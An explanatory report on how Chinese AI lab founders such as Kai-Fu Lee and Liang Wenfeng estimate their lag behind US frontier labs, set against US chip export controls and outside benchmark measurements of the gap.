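# How Chinese AI lab founders assess their gap behind US frontier labs

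## The speakers, the chip restrictions and what "behind" can mean

Since 2024 the founders and technical heads of China's leading AI companies have said in public how far they think they trail the US frontier labs. A frontier lab is a company whose models are among the most capable in the world at the time, which here means mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some put the gap at a few months, while others doubt that it is closing at all. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure different things. Their remarks also matter outside the industry, because the US restricts sales of AI chips to China partly to keep its lead, and the people who run the Chinese labs are among the few who know first-hand how the restrictions affect their work.

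### Five labs

Liang Wenfeng, who rarely gives interviews, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. It grew out of a side project at his quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer.

Kai-Fu Lee is the speaker best known in the West. He ran Google's China business in the 2000s, became a venture capitalist, and started 01.AI in Beijing in 2023. In 2025 the company stopped training very large models and turned to business software that runs on other labs' models, including DeepSeek's. Since then Lee has assessed China's frontier labs more as a customer than as a competitor.

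Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, is by far the largest of the five. Its Qwen team publishes open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run or modify the model. A closed model is available only through its owner's service. By March 2026 other developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China. Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, was Qwen's technical lead when he made his remarks.

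Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, is a spin-off of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, co-founded it and is its chief scientist. In January 2025 the US put the company on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin, a younger researcher, started it in Beijing in 2023 and runs it.

In December 2026 the most capable public models are still American. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls the frontier largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies close enough to produce competitive models. Chinese labs make the best open-weight models, which trail the American leaders by some months. In the summer, within days of new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model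 gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, as the article discloses.

### Export controls, October 2022 to November 2026

The US Commerce Department announced its first broad chip export controls on 7 October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for AI, and restricted Chinese chipmakers' access to the machines they would need to make equivalents.

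Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that passed data between chips more slowly. DeepSeek used the H800. In October 2023 the bureau restricted those too, and Nvidia followed with the H20, a modified H100 with fewer cores, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia tuned the H20 for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. The H20 is weak at training, which means building the model from data and depends more on raw computing speed. In December 2024 the bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and more chipmaking tools, and it added 140 more companies to the Entity List.

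The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened chip restrictions. In April 2025 it told Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell the H20 in China, which stopped the trade, and by August it had approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. By then China's internet regulator had raised security concerns about the H20, and the Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid it.

Much the same happened with the H200, a far stronger chip. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and less advanced chips. One condition limits shipments of a chip to China to half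 of what its maker has shipped to customers in the US.

By May the US had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba. But in July a senior Commerce official told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The delay was now in Beijing, where the state planning agency approves each purchase separately. ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 chips in the summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In early November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training but should prefer Chinese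 processors for inference.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. The H20 and H200 are both Hopper chips. At the start of December 2026, US rules allow sales of both under licence and Beijing admits small numbers of H200s, but Nvidia is shipping neither.

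Chinese companies have other ways to get computing power. They buy weaker chips that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million Nvidia graphics cards of one such type. They also buy through intermediaries, which is expensive. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. And they rent chips in data centres abroad, which became harder on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

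### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and several of the speakers were reacting to it when they gave their estimates. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This makes it more accurate on hard problems in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had shown the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but did not disclose its method or the raw steps. R1 scored close to o1, and DeepSeek published its weights and described the method. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces the attempts that reach correct answers.

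R1 was also cheap to run, for a reason that comes up again and again in what the founders say. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a network split into many parts of which only a few work on any given piece of text. The parameters in those few parts are the active parameters, and they largely set the cost. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations needed for training at

6 × active parameters × pieces of text in the training data.

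Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active ones, so by this rule its training took about a thirtieth of the computation that a trillion-parameter model with all its parameters active would need on the same data. As Luong notes, DeepSeek's R1 helped make this design popular for large open models, though DeepSeek did not invent it.

DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model beneath R1, used about $5.6 million of chip time. That figure excluded staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, but many readers took it for the cost of the whole project. The market value of US technology companies fell by about $1 trillion in total. R1 is weaker evidence that the export controls had failed than many people took it to be, because DeepSeek trained on the H800, which was legal to sell to China until October 2023. R1 does show how much a good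 team could get out of chips that the first version of the controls allowed.

### Four meanings of the gap

A founder who says China is behind may mean any of four things, and a lab can do well on one and badly on another.

The most quotable measure is the lag, the time between a US model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. If a US model released in January reaches some test score and a Chinese model released in August matches it, the lag by release date is seven months. But labs hold models back for testing and safety work. If the US lab had its model ready in September, four months before release, the lag is eleven months, or ten if the Chinese lab also held its model back for a month. OpenAI's delay with GPT-4 was longer than four months; it finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Outsiders can usually see only the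 release dates. Someone who runs a lab knows when its own model was ready but has to guess about everyone else's.

The lag also depends on the test. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and it cost about a quarter as much. Luong, who reports the tie, still judges the closed US models slightly ahead by most measures.

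Compute efficiency is how much ability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. A lab that needs twice as much compute as a rival for the same result is behind in this sense, even if both release their models on the same day. Better model designs, cleaner data and better training methods all raise efficiency, and none of them needs an export licence. These improvements also spread, because rivals can use a method once a lab publishes it, and the Chinese labs publish a great deal.

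A lab can also be behind in its stock of compute, the chips it owns or can rent. Analysts often count this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power as a mixed collection of chips. Figures for individual labs are scarce, so people use proxies, which vary widely. The largest US training run in Luong's comparison for 2025, xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Capital spending gives a smaller ratio, between about 3.5 and 9 to 1. Four US companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for the main Chinese cloud providers by one estimate and up to $98 billion for China by another. Spending is an imperfect proxy because Chinese buyers on the unofficial market get fewer chips for the same money.

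The effects of lower efficiency and fewer chips multiply: if a lab needs twice the compute for each result and has a fifth of the chips, it can do a tenth of what its rival can. A chip shortage also first affects work that release dates don't reflect. Chips that serve users are not available for research, and a lab that is short of chips will usually keep its one big training run and cut the experiments that might have led to the next idea.

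The last meaning of "behind" concerns the chance of taking the lead, which can be poor even when the lag is short. Following is easier than leading because the follower knows that a result is possible, can often work out roughly how to achieve it, and can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab could stay three months behind for ten years this way. So a founder who says "a few months" and another who gives China poor odds of overtaking do not necessarily contradict each other.

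### Translation and audience

Most of these statements were made in Chinese and reach English readers through a translator, sometimes by way of a summary of a transcript, so small word choices matter. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can be translated as "general AI" or "artificial general intelligence". Luong points out that in Chinese documents it refers to broadly capable AI and does not imply that the AI matches human intelligence. A founder who says that China is close to it may therefore be making a modest claim or an enormous one. "Gap" is also ambiguous, and could mean any of the four kinds unless the speaker adds a unit.

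The audience matters as much. Investors want to hear that the lab is catching up and that their money will close the gap. Zhipu has had public shareholders to consider since it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Founders risk less by sounding pessimistic to other researchers, and they often use press interviews partly to recruit. Officials decide who gets the scarce chips, so a lab head who tells them in Beijing that compute is the bottleneck may well be right, but is also asking for chips. American supporters of the export controls can then quote the same statement as proof that the controls work.

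## Kai-Fu Lee's estimates in months, 2024 to 2026

Kai-Fu Lee has given at least five estimates of China's lag since 2024. They fell from 6–9 months to about 3, then rose, reaching as much as a year in December 2026. The estimates changed partly because Lee was measuring different things in different interviews.

### From nine months to three

In September 2024, Lee told a private equity forum that the top Chinese companies' language models were six to nine months behind their US counterparts. According to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*, less advanced Chinese models might be about 15 months behind the US, which would put them six to nine months behind the top Chinese models.

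Six months later, Lee gave a much lower estimate in an interview with Reuters in Hong Kong. He said China had been "behind in everything" but was now "probably three months behind in some of the core technologies" and ahead in some specific areas, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*.

The reason was DeepSeek, which had released R1 two months earlier. Lee was impressed that its researchers had found their own way to train a reasoning model. He also thought China had pulled ahead in infrastructure software engineering, which means writing the code that divides a training run among thousands of chips and keeps them all busy. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data from its neighbours, so better code raises compute efficiency without extra chips. DeepSeek had more to gain from this than an American lab did, because its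 H800 chips exchanged data more slowly.

Lee called the US chip sanctions a "double edged sword" that caused short-term difficulties but forced Chinese companies to innovate. In an undated interview with the consultancy Capgemini, *Open vs. closed AI models*, he similarly said that Chinese labs asked what they could do excellently with the chips they had, and aimed for very good performance rather than the best. The claim that sanctions forced innovation is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with more chips. It is also a weak argument that the controls backfired, because American labs can use DeepSeek's published methods too, and on more chips.

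### Up again in 2026

In the Capgemini interview, Lee gave the older figure of six to nine months. In a Bloomberg interview around the start of September 2026, he said that Chinese open models offered the top level of six months earlier at a third of the price, according to *李开复重磅发声* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). In an English summary of the interview, Lee adds that the gap was three to four years when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In early December, the Japanese business daily Nikkei reported that Lee now put China six to twelve months behind in performance and still catching up, according to Phoenix's *李开复谈中美AI* (2026).

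The apparent reversal arises because Lee's low figure of March 2025 covered only "some of the core technologies", while his other estimates compare models as a whole. His whole-model estimates were six to nine months in 2024 and six to twelve months in 2026. By those estimates, the gap has not narrowed in two years and may have widened slightly.

*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in early 2025. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, puts R1 130 days behind, which goes back to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Lee's estimate of three months was therefore slightly low, but close. The newsletter Interconnects attributes R1's closeness to a lab that was "extremely quick to pivot" to reasoning models, faster than many American companies.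 That kind of advantage lasts only until the American companies make the same change.

### How outsiders count the months

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch measures the Chinese lag as the number of days since the leading US model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it.

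Epoch AI's newer figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair stand-in for the gap between China and the US, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the US frontier models are closed. Epoch AI estimated an average gap of three months in October 2025 and later calculated an average of four months for January to May 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, gets longer lags. It borrows its method from school testing, where the same exam reveals both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

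pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five fields such as mathematics and software engineering. It then checks when US models reached the same ability.

CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in spring 2026, level with GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a gap of only two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests are not public. On one of the non-public tests, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%.

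CAISI's next overall assessment was of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judges the model similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it six months behind by release date. In cyber skills alone, it matched a model from February, which puts it four months behind. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, so it isn't a disinterested party. But *How far behind are open models?* also finds a difference between public and private tests, with open models trailing by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Labs can tune a model to questions they have seen, and public questions leak into training data.

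The shortest recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first achieved an equal or better score to when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Raschka notes that the count leaves out private models.

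Epoch and Raschka measure the gap from different starting dates, and this alone can change the result. Suppose the best US model scores 100 in January and its successor scores 110 in June. A Chinese model that reaches 100 in July is six months behind by Raschka's method but one month behind by Epoch's.

Lee's latest range of six to twelve months is therefore at the pessimistic end. It agrees best with the private tests and is well above what Raschka finds. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, Ahmed (2026) warns that the lag could reach nine months in the future, given the export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

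A month also represents more progress than it used to. In July the blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's model was at least four months behind, and probably six. That was fewer than before, but the post added that "the months are denser now". On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lag equals seven points at the faster rate and three at the slower one. So even if Lee's estimate in months had stayed the same, the difference in ability could have doubled.

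### Why 6% is not a number of months

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, reports the gap as a percentage difference in test performance. Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

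To turn a score gap into months, one has to know how fast the frontier is rising on the same test:

lag ≈ gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month.

Suppose the leading US model scores 80 and the best Chinese model scores 75, about 6% lower. The lag is five months if the frontier gains a point a month, but 20 months if the test is nearly saturated and the frontier gains only a quarter of a point a month. Scores bunch together near the top of an old test, so the percentage gap can shrink while the lag in months stays the same.

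The percentage gap also depends on where a scale starts. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, has 368, a gap of 8%. Adding 1,000 to every score would reduce the gap to 2%, but the lag would still be 93 days. The choice of test matters just as much. Stanford's AI Index put the best US model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was several times larger.

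Converting a gap in points to months is unreliable, even for a single index with a known rate of progress. Epoch's average gap for early 2026 was eight points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months, but the lag measured directly was four months. US scores rise in jumps, and soon after a jump the gap in points is large while the lag is still short. Bloomberg Intelligence's falling numbers are decent evidence that Chinese models have gained ground on the tests it follows, but they can't be used to confirm or refute an estimate in months.

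### iPhone and Android

Since then, Lee has mainly argued that the remaining months matter less than price and reach. He compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Apple, which made the best phone and kept it closed and expensive. He compares the Chinese labs to Google with Android, because they make something almost as good, sell it cheaply and win more of the market, especially in developing countries where few people can afford an iPhone. Nikkei reported him as saying that the American companies may still make enormous profits, and that DeepSeek had built a model that covers 90% of uses at 5% to 10% of what Anthropic spends.

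Openness is part of the Chinese labs' strategy. Lee told Bloomberg in November 2025 that each big US lab is betting on being first to artificial general intelligence and taking the whole market (transcribed by the blogger mvark, 2025, in *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*). The Chinese labs also compete, but they learn from each other's published models, like a study group. Lee told Capgemini more bluntly that Chinese companies share their models because they could not win with closed ones.

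Lee also says that DeepSeek may have only 1% to 3% of the computing power of its US competitors. Epoch's estimates of training compute make that believable. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp used about 6% as much training compute as GPT-5 and under 1% as much as xAI's Grok 4, although the figures for both American models are speculative and the compute used in a single training run doesn't measure a lab's total computing power. Lee says China invests less than 10% of what the US does, which is slightly below even the lowest estimate based on capital spending for 2025.

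There is good evidence that the cheap models are spreading. In a November 2026 report that is otherwise hostile to them, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because of their cost, customization and near-frontier performance. It also found no American open model that competed on price and performance. Raschka's figures support this, with the best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. China Daily, a state-run paper, reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the month to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Developers who shop around on OpenRouter probably care more about price than most users do.

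The price advantage between models of equal ability is smaller than Lee suggests. A third of the price is about right when the comparison is with an American flagship. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists an open model that scores two index points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price. But American companies also sell smaller, cheaper models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with one of these, GPT-5.4 mini, which was about as capable. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Much of the discount Lee describes is available on any model, Chinese or American, that is months behind the best.

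The analogy has a second weakness. The House committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, China's cheaper models depend on American labs first paying to develop more expensive ones.

### What 01.AI sells

When Lee gave his first estimate, 01.AI was trying to keep up with the frontier. In May 2024 it had launched Yi-Large, a closed model for businesses priced well below OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, as Fortune (2024) reported. By March 2025 it had stopped trying to keep up and turned to business software. Lee told Reuters that investing in its own models had become "courageous" for a startup, given the well-funded giants and fast-improving open alternatives. 01.AI's revenue was $15 million in 2024, and Lee expected several times that in 2025.

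Since then Lee has had no model of his own to promote, which makes his estimates in months more credible. He has also been willing to raise them. His claim that the months hardly matter is less credible, because 01.AI makes money when companies decide that a cheap open model is good enough and that the hard part is deploying it. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Li, 2026) summarises a February 2026 dialogue on Chinese state media. In it, Lee described a business much like 01.AI's when he said that the most valuable use of AI agents was in business software and that startups did best in areas the giants were ignoring.

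## Liang Wenfeng on efficiency, originality and chips, 2024 and 2026

Kai-Fu Lee based his lowest estimate of the gap on what DeepSeek had achieved with R1. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has been gloomier. The two long public accounts of his views are an interview from July 2024 and what appears to be the transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026. In 2024 he blamed the gap mostly on a Chinese habit of imitation, and in 2026 on a shortage of chips.

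### Four times the compute

Liang gave the interview to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese technology news site 36Kr, two months after DeepSeek released V2. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an English translation of the interview. V2 cost about a seventieth as much to run as GPT-4 Turbo and set off a price war in China. Waves asked why DeepSeek had designed its own model structure when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Liang replied that Llama's structure was about two generations behind the frontier in efficiency, and then estimated the size of the Chinese shortfall.

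Liang thought the best Chinese labs might need twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because their model structures and training methods were weaker. They might also need twice as much data to teach a model the same thing, which would bring the total to four times the compute for the same result.

The two shortfalls multiply because twice the text requires twice the calculations, and if each calculation also achieves half as much, the lab needs four times as many in total. Liang did not explain how he arrived at either factor of two, and both are probably round guesses.

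He didn't convert the shortfall into time either, but one can do so roughly. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by *r* each year, a lab that needs *k* times as much compute as the leader is behind by

lag in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *r*.

With *k* = 4 and *r* = 3, the formula gives a gap of about 1.3 years. The threefold annual improvement is an assumption; the gap would be two years if methods improved twofold annually, or one year if they improved fourfold. Later in the interview, Liang said people often put the gap at one or two years, which is consistent with his fourfold shortfall. The formula covers only methods, not how many chips each lab has.

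### Originality and imitation

Liang thought originality mattered more than the lag of one or two years. "The real gap is the difference between originality and imitation," he said, and without a change China would always be a follower. By his account, Chinese companies had spent thirty years waiting for the West to produce better hardware and software, then making money from applications.

Liang thought China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people to invent things. He didn't think the problem was money, since ByteDance and Tencent were very profitable. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, Chinese investors and big companies decided the gap was too wide and turned to applications.

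Liang offered DeepSeek as a counterexample. The main invention in its V2 model was a new form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. It cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. The idea came from one young researcher, and DeepSeek built a team around it and spent months getting it to work. Nobody on the V2 team had come back from abroad, and anyone at the company could use the training cluster without asking permission.

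The release of R1 six months later made this argument look very strong. But DeepSeek is only one lab, and its resources were unusual. Thanks to Liang's hedge fund, it was the only Chinese company outside the tech giants with a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which made it much easier to let researchers try things without approval. Even then, Liang said that money had never been the problem and that the practical limit was bans on shipments of advanced chips.

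### The leaked transcript

The 2026 account is less reliable. In May 2026 DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time, more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which Liang contributed 20 billion. He also spoke to investors online for four hours. In July a PDF purporting to be the transcript spread across the Chinese internet. Zhang summarised it for the business news service Yicai on 23 July in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, and noted that neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed it. They do not appear to have done so since.

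The meeting itself almost certainly took place. About five weeks before the leak, *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) described a "four-hour meeting" that people in the industry were talking about. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), published the same day, reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May that he was committed to artificial general intelligence.

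The exact wording is uncertain because the text reads like the output of speech-recognition software, with unfinished sentences and garbled names. In the Chinese version on the financial site Gelonghui, an investor asks about catching up with "Office" and "MIS", which are very probably Anthropic's models Opus and Mythos. The newsletter The Low Down, which translated the questions and answers, took "MIS" for a piece of DeepSeek's training software. If the investor meant Anthropic's models, Liang was fairly certain that DeepSeek would match Opus, while matching Mythos was only a goal.

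His estimate of the lag is just as imprecise. Zhang gives it as 12 to 18 months. In the Chinese text Liang, evidently thinking aloud, says 12 months, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, then "two years" to put it simply, and finally one to two years, all within a few sentences. Most of these figures are longer than the eight months that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though CAISI's methods give long lags. Liang may have been counting models that outsiders could not test, since he also told the investors that one unreleased American model was a long way ahead.

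### A twentieth of the compute, a tenth of the size

Liang acknowledged the lag but boasted that DeepSeek had managed with a twentieth of the compute that the Americans used. He wanted DeepSeek to have a larger fraction of their compute and be only three to six months behind. He thought it might overtake them in a few chosen areas, but that doing so across the board was unrealistic while the compute gap remained so large.

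A twentieth of the compute is believable for training, since it is close to Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp against GPT-5. But some of that gap reflects timing rather than DeepSeek's efficiency, because a lab that reaches a result later needs less compute to get there. If methods improve threefold a year, a result takes a third of the original compute after 12 months and about a fifth after 18, so timing would explain a factor of three to five. The remaining factor of four to seven would have to come from better engineering or from learning from other labs' work. That would still be a striking improvement on 2024, when Liang estimated that Chinese labs were a factor of four behind. However, it is unclear from the transcript whether he was comparing similar models or all the compute each side owns.

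According to the transcript, DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalents", presumably H100-equivalents, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview quoted an analyst's best guess that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. If the transcript is right, that guess was far too high.

The shortage limits the size of DeepSeek's models. Liang said the largest models in the world had about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones tens of billions, roughly a tenfold difference. American labs don't publish these numbers, so his figure of 800 billion is an estimate.

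As a rule of thumb, training a model with ten times the active parameters on the same text takes ten times the compute. Labs usually train bigger models on more text, so ten times is a minimum. If the text also grew tenfold, training would take a hundred times the compute. The phrase "tens of billions" is also loose, since 800 billion is ten times 80 billion but 25 times the 32 billion active parameters in Moonshot's Kimi K2.

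Liang thought that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek couldn't afford this even if it spent all 50 billion yuan, and it couldn't afford to run the model afterwards. He said it could force such a model through training, but couldn't do the experiments that should come first. He had set the size of DeepSeek's models based on what its chips allowed, and had seen no sign that larger ones would stop improving. So DeepSeek would first get as much as it could out of models with tens of billions of active parameters. If things went well, it might start training one with about 150 billion at the end of 2026.

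### Whether compute explains everything

Liang went further and said that all the differences between China and the US, in talent, models and applications, came down to compute. He said the two countries draw on much the same people, since nearly half of the smartest Chinese researchers stay in China, but researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and so learn less.

That is a reasonable account of talent, but Liang's remarks about data labelling show that it does not extend to everything. Labelling means having people write or grade examples that teach a model what a good answer is. Liang first said the problem was cost. Expert labelling is as expensive in China as in the US, and DeepSeek could not spend as much as American labs, so about half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. When another investor asked whether the new funding would help, he said that the bottleneck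 was time rather than money or chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier, while Chinese labs had been labelling for only about half a year and would need perhaps another year to do it well.

Labelling matters to Liang, who also said that data made up almost half of a model. American labs may have started early because they had more money and chips, as Liang hinted, but getting more chips now would not give DeepSeek the missing years of labelling.

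Export controls only partly explain the shortage of compute. Liang said China also invests less capital than the US and divides it among too many labs, while the US has about three that matter. He expected the number of Chinese labs to fall to three or four.

Most of what Liang said in 2026 is compatible with his 2024 interview. In 2024 he was explaining why Chinese companies rarely invented anything. By 2026 his own company had done so, and he was explaining why it was still behind. His research bets had changed, however. In 2024 he named three: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), and natural language. By 2026 he treated multimodality as only a component and expected the next breakthrough to be continual learning, which would let a model learn a job over a couple of months, as a new employee does. Nobody knows how to build this. Liang said that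 looking for it takes ideas and very few chips, and he compared the search to a lucky dip that anyone can try.

Liang's two accounts suggest that chips determine how quickly a lab can follow a known path, but that finding the next path depends on ideas. In 2024 he also said that more investment does not equal more innovation, which is hard to reconcile with his later claim that compute explains every difference. That claim is best read as an exaggeration, made to people whose money he intended to spend on chips. It does point to a risk in his 2024 view, though. If a DeepSeek researcher discovered continual learning and DeepSeek published the method, as it usually does, the labs with the most chips could make the most use of it.

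### Huawei in place of Nvidia

Liang was far more hopeful about doing without Nvidia. He said that Huawei's 950 SuperPoD, which joins thousands of Ascend 950 chips into one system, could do everything Nvidia's GB300 systems can. He said it would take four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip, and that they would arrive about two years later and cost perhaps one and a half to two times as much.

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300, the processor in the GB300, can perform 13.5 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second and Huawei's Ascend 950 can perform 2 quadrillion, so on paper one B300 equals 6.75 Ascend 950s. But AI chips often have to wait for data from memory, and the B300 gets that data only twice as fast as the 950DT, the version of the 950 with the better memory. Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip lies between these figures and could be fair for some work.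 His price also looks reasonable, because Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which would make four 950DTs twice as expensive as one B300.

According to Epoch, the gap is probably wider in practice than on paper because Nvidia's software keeps its chips busier. The SuperPoD's 8,192 chips also cannot all exchange data at full speed at once, unlike the 72 in an Nvidia rack. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this matters.

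Liang's estimate of a two-year gap is based on delivery dates. Huawei's SuperPoD was due in the second half of 2026, two years after Nvidia's GB200 came out. Epoch compares individual chips and estimates that Huawei will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Liang and Epoch agree that Huawei can't make enough chips. Liang said Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's chips, while the big internet companies got well over 100,000. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output. Only about 320,000 of them would be 950DTs, and the 200,000 chips Liang wanted for one very large model would use up most of those.

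Liang expected the chip shortage to last through 2028 but not for another five years. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from 880,000 in 2026. That would greatly ease Chinese labs' shortage, as Liang hoped, but it would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Liang's boldest forecast was that within a year everyone would see that the software for Chinese chips was no longer a problem. Programmers write most AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and it runs badly or not at all on other chips. DeepSeek was rewriting its code in TileLang, a simpler language that can work with different chips and loses only 1% to 2% of their speed.

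DeepSeek had reason to be careful. According to Epoch, the company once tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it never completed a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported some progress with refining an existing model, but Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

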